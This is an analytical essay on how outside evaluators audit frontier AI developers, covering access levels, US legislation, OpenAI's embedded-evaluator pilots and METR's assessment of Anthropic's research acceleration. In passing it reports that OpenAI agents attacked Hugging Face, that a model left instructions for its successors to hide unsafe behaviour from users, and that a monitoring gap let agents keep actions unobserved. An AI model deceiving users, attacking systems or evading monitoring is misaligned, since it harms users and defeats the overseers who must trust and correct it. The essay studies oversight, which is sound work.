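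Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. For example, the safeguards on a released model can hide what it could do without them, so an evaluator may need a version that doesn't refuse requests. Information about the developer's own tests can show what the developer didn't test. Time also matters. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

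Developers have legitimate reasons for restricting access. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry what they learn from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures such as temporary accounts, activity records and interfaces that let evaluators analyse a model without copying it, but they acknowledge that some tools for private access are still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

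The levels would make disputes about access much clearer, because "AL1 access" is more specific than "appropriate access". But someone would still have to decide which level a model needs, so the disputes would not end. A developer could offer black-box access and call it best practice, and the evaluator could reply that the Code often calls for at least the state of the art. It is also hard to know whether a model is a significant jump in capability before anyone has evaluated it thoroughly. If the developer's own tests miss the jump, outside evaluators may get too little access to find it.

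Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the Code's phrases using their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. If evaluators and developers adopted the levels anyway, they could become a professional norm that gives the Code's wording a definite meaning. This would be quicker than amending the Code, but companies would strongly influence which level became normal, because evaluators need their consent.

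### American measures for frontier developers

California has begun by defining who counts as an AI evaluator. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on this, Jefferson Public Radio reports. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators. AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether evaluators should have to work inside the companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit.

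California therefore passed laws about the people and organisations that do audits before deciding what an audit should consist of. This order makes some sense, because a registry could make it easier to find out who is responsible for a bad audit, and methods are changing too quickly to fix in a statute. But registration may also lead people to assume that a registered evaluator has performed an adequate audit when the state has not yet defined one.

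Illinois SB 315 will require the largest developers to be audited, whereas California's registry alone doesn't stop a developer from declining an audit. The choice of evaluator will also matter more to these developers, because they can no longer avoid an unfavourable report by not commissioning one. By Kaplow's reasoning, it is better to leave the details of the audits open when the law covers so few developers, but a small number of evaluators could then end up defining what the law requires.

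A law can also fill gaps on auditor competence by referring to an outside standard. In 2024 *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* found that most proposed policies on AI audits offered little guidance on auditors' qualifications, quality control or how to carry out the work. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 provides part of this guidance by setting requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. A competent auditor could complete such an audit without testing a model, so the standard is of limited help in deciding whether a frontier model is dangerous.

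The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would set testing requirements. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the Republican Jay Obernolte supports it and that the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September 2026. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an international system for evaluating commercial AI will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one. But nearly 30 countries have already supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, and Canada's ambassador to the United Nations suggested that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's.

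The accord that six companies signed at the White House that month is voluntary. A company can also keep its promise to work with an external "auditor or evaluator" by hiring someone who only tests a model and reports a score, without asking any outsider whether its safety practices are good enough.

### Does compulsion produce better audits?

O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors may then struggle to win support for deeper changes. This is a serious concern for AI because the most useful findings may be about things the law does not list. Their guidelines recommend examining a company's internal incentives as well as its technology, but staff could easily treat questions about incentives as outside a legally defined audit.

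This view has some support in New York, where auditors rarely looked beyond the required categories. But several told Groves and colleagues that the law had made broader work possible. One told clients it was their "golden opportunity" to change things, and another said an audit had got a company's staff thinking about responsible AI. These auditors also sold the broader services, and two said such work paid better than helping with audits, so their enthusiasm isn't strong evidence that applicants benefited.

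Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that a company may use voluntary testing to reassure the public without seriously looking for problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. A company can also stop a voluntary review when it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders may never learn what the review would have found.

The audits based on random scores show that companies can stage compulsory reviews as well as voluntary ones. A legal duty prevents this only if someone competent checks the work, and New York's officials mostly didn't. But because employers had to post their results, Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores, the missing data and the inconsistent ratios. By contrast, in the 2022 survey of algorithm auditors, most of whose work was voluntary or confidential, only four of 43 supplied the results of an audit.

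Some employers may have abandoned their audits even though the law requires a new one every year. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could locate a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the software, and some may have posted the new audit where nobody could find it. The rest may have skipped the audit because they noticed that nobody was checking.

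## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and no law set the terms. Evaluators and developers had each published what they thought the terms should be, so comparing those documents with the signed agreements shows which of the evaluators' norms the companies accepted.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its first proposal was that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match that commitment and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

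That phrase is vague, because employees don't all see the same things. A recruiter can't read the training code, and a researcher may know little about another team's project. In October METR suggested a more usable version, quoted in Mother Jones, in which evaluators would ideally have the access of "an employee studying similar questions". An evaluator who felt shut out could then ask what that employee can access.

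Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that problems like the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face arose too early in development to be caught by tests of the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model about to be released. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor.

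For its own programme, Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's AI company, and pays it directly. Anthropic has also called for pooled funding, which is consistent with direct payment if that is a stopgap until somebody sets up a pool. Accenture's many other clients may not make it independent of Anthropic, since the pollution audit firms in Gujarat also had many clients. Direct payment could also become the norm if later developers cite Anthropic's arrangement as normal practice.

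Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish. The AI Evaluator Forum had released its letter on embedding four days earlier.

### METR and Redwood's pilot

OpenAI had already tried a version of embedding that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

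The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. This is good evidence that outsiders with access to code can find faults that a company's own staff missed. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood did not verify the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose those redactions independently. There were good reasons to withhold some details, since describing how to evade monitoring could help someone do it. Those reasons don't justify hiding the fact that OpenAI removed something. If redactions aren't disclosed, readers can't tell whether a passage is short because OpenAI cut it or because there was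 little to say.

METR and Redwood had been freer to disclose redactions in some earlier evaluations, and they said they expected more transparency in future ones. They accepted the tighter restriction in exchange for unusually deep access, and told readers so. Accepting a restriction openly does less harm to the norm than accepting it quietly, because other evaluators learn that it was a concession rather than standard practice.

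Wider access is of limited use to evaluators who don't have enough time to review the material. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit also investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'.

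### The four agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The details of each agreement are in the assessors' own announcements, chiefly Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and in passages of OpenAI's text that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

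| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture bad behaviour | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Length | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December | A first phase confined to that run | A continuing collaboration |
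| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Output | Two public reports | A public report, and an unredacted one for a board committee | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

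(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for succeeding at tasks.)

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its main readers are the OpenAI researchers whose models it will help to improve, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work is useful, but calling Goodfire an independent assessor invites readers to trust its published findings more than a contractor's. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is true, the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers should still know that OpenAI is a possible future buyer.

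In October, METR published a proposal for assessing the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is narrower. Within the chosen run and the agreed limits, however, METR will set its own priorities and decide which experiments to repeat or change. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

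Apollo had more success in setting the questions. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (1 October 2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models never attempted it in internal use, and reasoning behind it would be detected. The pilot announced six weeks later examines the same four claims, almost word for word.

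OpenAI has already published an example of the behaviour Apollo is looking for. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo has also worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and will now judge whether training encouraged behavior very similar to scheming. This experience should help Apollo know where to look, but it may also make Apollo slower to doubt methods it has already studied with the company. As with factory auditors who return to the same site, a second opinion from a newcomer would be worth having.

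Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in the most detail:

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact with staff | Employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Limits on access | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access |
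| Redactions | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Cannot publish | What employees said, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Can publish | Questions it couldn't assess, and how redactions or refused attestations affected its conclusions | What it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

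The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, although it will be able to examine at least one. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority will see them, but outsiders will have to trust the committee to act.

Transluce can appeal to the same committee about access, redactions or other conditions. Disagreements go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, though Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This is better than having no appeal, but the committee belongs to the foundation's board, and a three-week dispute could use up half of a six-week pilot.

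Transluce and its staff are taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check who will be reading its code, but it could use the same power to reject a researcher it finds inconvenient and cite security as the reason. It would help if Transluce also reported any rejections.

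OpenAI's protocols for all four assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which delay someone's move to a new job. A cooling-off period can protect OpenAI's secrets by delaying an evaluator's move to a rival, or protect the evaluator's verdict by delaying a move to OpenAI itself. Reuters reports that companies fear embedded staff could carry proprietary information to competitors. For readers of the evaluations, protecting the verdict matters more. One METR evaluator, for example, was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company.

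### Saying what they couldn't see

Apollo and Transluce both accepted many limits on what they could see. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has secured much the same right and will document its conditions using AEF-1.

A simple calculation shows why evaluators would treat this as a minimum. Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability q that a model attempted subversion once, at some random point in a training run. An evaluator examines a fraction f of the run, would certainly notice an attempt in that part, and reports finding nothing. The reader should now put the probability at

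q(1 − f) / (q(1 − f) + 1 − q)

With q = 30%, a clean report covering 90% of the run lowers the probability to about 4%, while one covering 20% lowers it only to about 26%. The evaluator may have written the same sentence in both reports, so a reader who doesn't know f can't tell how reassuring it should be. If the evaluator can't disclose f, people may mistake a narrow check for a thorough one because they trust the evaluator.

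Meta-transparency also exposes refusals that nobody outside the company would otherwise know about. If OpenAI refuses a request, the refusal appears in a public report next to an explanation of what the evaluator couldn't conclude. People are then more likely to notice when a company is obstructive, and the company doesn't have to reveal any trade secrets. This may be why OpenAI was willing to agree to it.

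A dispute over the scope of Apollo's pilot may have been an early test. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Apollo's announcement had described work across training, evaluations and internal deployment. This is a single short quotation in a minor outlet, and OpenAI may have meant only the first of the pilot's two stages. If the report is accurate, Apollo was able to complain publicly within weeks, which METR and Redwood could not have done about their redactions.

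An important weakness of this right is that evaluators can disclose only the gaps they know about. Transluce can list every document it asked for and didn't get, but it can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists. OpenAI's employees are best placed to tell it about such documents.

### Talking to employees

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees "help you find your blind spots." She thought only two of the four assessors were really able to talk to employees.

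Apollo's terms restrict even those conversations. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. A company might reasonably want this rule to prevent leaks and to stop people without the full facts from speaking for it. But an employee with a serious worry about a colleague's safety work would have to raise it with the company's knowledge, and the most worried employees are probably the least willing to do that.

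The attestation rule is easier to defend. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects against gossip and misunderstandings, and makes the company answerable for what it confirms. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, but the public learns much less from "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about its monitoring" than it would from the statement itself.

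Employees' position became more sensitive in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. Two of them link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators.

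The claim of a link comes from the former employees, who are one side of a dispute with their employer, and the timing doesn't prove it. OpenAI says publicly that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. But whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they could affect the evaluations. An employee who is unsure why a colleague lost his job has reason to say less to the next evaluator, whose report can't include what the employee withheld. The Forum's letter asked developers not to retaliate against evaluators, who at least have another employer. It would make sense to ask for similar protection for the staff who help them.

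### How far from employee access?

Most of the people involved agree that the pilots don't provide what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. According to EconoTimes, researchers at Nightingale said the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result.

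Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. This access matters for one of Apollo's four claims, that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, because an engineer who saw a model do something odd might well mention it on Slack before anyone filed a report. OpenAI could have good reasons for withholding access, since the messages are likely to contain personal matters and legal advice. Limiting assessors to a few relevant channels, or to a search for agreed terms, would address much of the privacy concern.

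OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it hopes these pilots will help establish best practices. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The reply is partly right. No binding standard existed, and a company that lets outsiders examine unreleased models has good reason to start with a limited trial. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall well short of the pledge, but he also says people should be glad of them because nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign. Still, the lack of an agreed standard doesn't excuse a company from its own promise. Evaluators had published several proposals by November, and OpenAI could have adopted any of them.

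Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge. The pilots plausibly satisfy the accord, but employee-like access is a much stricter standard. When several standards apply and none is binding, a company can choose to present its work as meeting the one it has already satisfied.

### Whose terms prevailed

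The September and October documents let us compare what evaluators wanted with what they got. Apollo came up with its four claims itself. The right to describe limits looks like a shared norm, because METR and Redwood complained in October that they lacked it, and both Apollo and Transluce obtained it in November. Transluce's refusal of payment and use of AEF-1 are part of the evaluators' own practice.

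OpenAI's bargaining power explains more of the limits on access. The company decides which models, periods and employees the evaluators can examine. It also approves Transluce's team, and it narrowed METR's proposal. On 29 September, Apollo had argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Transluce chairs the Forum, whose letter had asked for the access that highly privileged employees have. Within two months, Apollo and Transluce had both signed agreements that gave them less access than these statements had called for.

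Some terms served both sides. Secure devices protect the company's secrets and also the evaluator's reputation, since an evaluator known for leaks would soon have no work. Giving the company time to fix a fault before publication is sensible when the fault is a way around monitoring. The delay becomes a problem only if the company can keep extending it, so a fixed number of days would be better than a promise to be reasonable.

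The terms also vary between assessors. Mother Jones treats this as a sign that the assessments aren't truly independent, since OpenAI could dictate different conditions to each assessor. Some variation is natural, because Goodfire's debugging and Transluce's review of tests need different things. But Apollo says its terms rule out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, while Transluce's description of its terms includes no such promise, and the subject of the assessments doesn't explain that difference. If the evaluators had compared drafts before signing, they could all have asked for the stronger wording.

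Bicchieri's account of norms helps explain the pattern. Each evaluator could agree to less than the letter demanded without giving up its principles, as long as it expected the others to do the same. Refusing to hide the limits was much easier because OpenAI gave up little by agreeing, and that norm survived.

Disclosure in one round can still strengthen evaluators' position in the next. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. By then Transluce should have published a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so anyone will be able to check whether the second agreement grants what OpenAI declined in the first.

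## One contested judgement: METR on the pace of AI research at Anthropic

By the time OpenAI announced its four pilots, METR had already finished a longer investigation at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff tried to work out how far AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, explains the worry. If each model does more of the work of building the next one, new models arrive sooner, and people have less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build its successor. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the usual name for this process.)

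METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). There was no agreed method for assessing this acceleration, and a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself depended on the result.

### The threshold

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways Anthropic could meet it. The first is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company doesn't think is close. The second is to "observe or expect" AI-assisted research to double the pace of progress. The policy defines doubling as making two years' worth of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year.

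Two is a precise number, but the rest of the provision is open-ended. Whoever applies it has to decide:

- How to measure progress. The policy warns that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.
- What the baseline is. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
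- Whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- Whether the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration if it continued.

Meeting the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to a pause. The company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and strengthen its security research and alignment tests. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone.

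In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of two. It invited METR to examine that claim.

### What METR measured

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and, as usual for METR, took no payment. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

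METR worked most closely with the two Anthropic researchers it considered the company's best informed on measuring acceleration. They collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help must have saved METR from many mistakes, but it also made any remaining mistakes more likely to be ones that Anthropic shared. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish later wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement would be stronger confirmation if the two sides had used separate data.

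The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. If a company's score rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, its growth rate would have risen 1.9-fold. METR estimated the same 1.9-fold increase for Anthropic, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with an increase below or above the policy's factor of two.

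Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that these were three internal models whose training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

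METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses, a wider range than the confidence interval. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. It could be too low if further automation is already speeding research up again.

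### How much of the speedup came from AI

The published part of METR's argument works largely by elimination. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. Rodriguez adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speedup but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. That left Anthropic's heavy use of AI as the main remaining explanation. METR put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. The argument is weaker if METR missed another explanation, and evaluators with different backgrounds might have suggested more.

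In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate into an equal speedup for the whole company.

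METR had been just as sceptical when Anthropic used a survey as part of its case. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the employee survey had problems with sample size and framing. METR still gave the polls little weight in November, when they pointed towards its own conclusion, which is a good sign that it applied a professional norm consistently.

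The 80% figure also shows why the wording of the threshold matters. Under the policy, automation only has to plausibly explain a substantial part of a doubling, and 80% surely counts as substantial. On a simple calculation, Anthropic would not have met a threshold that required AI to double the pace by itself. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

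The METR team did not fully agree. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most of the staff who worked on the assessment judged that the pace had doubled. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions internal disagreements and uncertainty. METR could show how much the disagreement matters by publishing each person's estimate, as in the first round of a Delphi study. A dissenting estimate of a 1.8-fold speedup should worry readers much less than one of 1.2.

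METR's conclusion also went against the team's expectations. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power. Evaluators who change their minds after seeing the evidence are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for. But readers can't see most of the evidence, so they can't judge how far it justified the change.

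### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was commenting on her colleagues' investigation, wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed already to have been crossed. She based this on her reading of their report and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's own statements changed considerably between August and November:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
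| --- | --- | --- |
| August | Public risk report | The acceleration is less than twofold |
| August | Private version of the same report | It is probably just under twofold, but could plausibly be more |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | The speedup is at least 1.5 times |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model doesn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
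| 10 November | Prospectus, amended again | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by what it expects |

The apparent disagreement is partly about dates, since the August report covered models up to 15 July and METR's main estimate was for October. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it. Cotra's judgement about November and Anthropic's about July could therefore both be correct.

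The measures differ too. An estimate of "at least 1.5" in September doesn't rule out a doubling, and the newer internal models raised the later estimate. The answer in the November system card was also about one model, whereas this part of the threshold concerns the company's pace across models. As Zinner points out, Mythos 5.2 could fall short of the threshold while the company as a whole met it.

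By 10 November, Cotra and Anthropic both thought the company had met the threshold, but for different reasons. Cotra relied on a report of past progress. Anthropic said it relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under the policy, either basis is enough. Allowing expectations makes sense because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend may act too late. But outsiders can check a measured trend more easily than a forecast, and in the filing Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

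The baseline is harder to settle. METR and Anthropic both think that causes other than AI were important when progress sped up in late 2025. In the earlier example, the company's score rose by 10 points a year and then by 19. If the first months at the faster rate count as "extended" progress without significant help from AI, the baseline becomes 19 and a doubling would require 38. If those months were too short to count, the baseline stays at 10 and a doubling would require 20, so the company is very close. Two evaluators could agree on every score and still disagree about the threshold because they interpreted "extended" differently.

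The wording of the August report raises a problem of candour. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" was therefore accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers of the public report could not tell how close the number was to two. The pollution auditors in Gujarat also favoured numbers just under the limit, but there is no evidence that Anthropic adjusted its measurements as they did.

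Anthropic used a document governed by securities law to announce that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks a lawsuit, so a rule written for shareholders may have prompted a clearer statement than the company's safety policy had. METR's report may also have influenced Anthropic, but the company had the same data. It had also warned on 2 November, three days before METR published, that it might soon meet the threshold.

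### What readers couldn't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. METR and Redwood Research had not been free to make such disclosures about redactions at OpenAI that summer. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

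Readers can still see the benchmark trend, but it mostly bears on whether the pace has doubled. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, which bears on whether AI caused the speedup. It also removed analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Forecasts for future models are also missing, although Anthropic based its decision partly on its expectations for them.

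METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

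Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." McCandlish explained further in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drove the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

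This argument is serious, because a detailed account of how to double the pace of AI research could be dangerous in a way that an embarrassing test score is not. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and Anthropic decided what to remove. The argument is also only against publishing the evidence to everyone, not against letting a second evaluator or a government institute read all 100 pages under the same confidentiality terms and report whether it agrees with METR. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

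McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy. The report could explain how the company interpreted the baseline, but it would not be an independent check on METR, since both analyses would draw on the same internal data.

### An evaluator in job talks

Readers have more reason to care about an evaluator's ties when they have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic was on this team. METR disclosed the conflict in the disclosures section of its own report, which Bak-Coleman links to, even though it could answer "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment.

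METR deserves credit for disclosing more than it was asked, but disclosure doesn't remove the influence. On a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people, one person's view could easily affect the result, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and the team is divided. It would be safest to take the person off the assessment as soon as the talks begin. If nobody else has the expertise needed, a colleague could redo the most important parts of that person's analysis. Readers would also need to know when the talks started and which conclusions the person worked on.

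Such a tie could bias the judgement in either direction. A candidate hoping to please Anthropic might have understated the acceleration, because meeting the threshold brings extra duties and scrutiny. But the candidate might also have had reason to overstate it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research was moving twice as fast. Its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration supported his case. A tie can still distort a judgement when outsiders can't predict the direction, and readers then find the distortion even harder to correct for.

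METR's record gives some reassurance that it is willing to displease Anthropic. Anthropic still gave METR deep access within months of METR's critical review in May. But this is only one case, and a developer that wanted to look open to scrutiny would have good reason to invite a known critic.

### When the company's argument was public

A year earlier, METR had reviewed a different judgement by Anthropic under conditions that made it easier for outsiders to follow. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed whether the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR.

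METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. METR had seen material the public had not, including an unredacted draft of the internal review, sample data from alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It had also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions most important to the argument, though it couldn't publish the answers.

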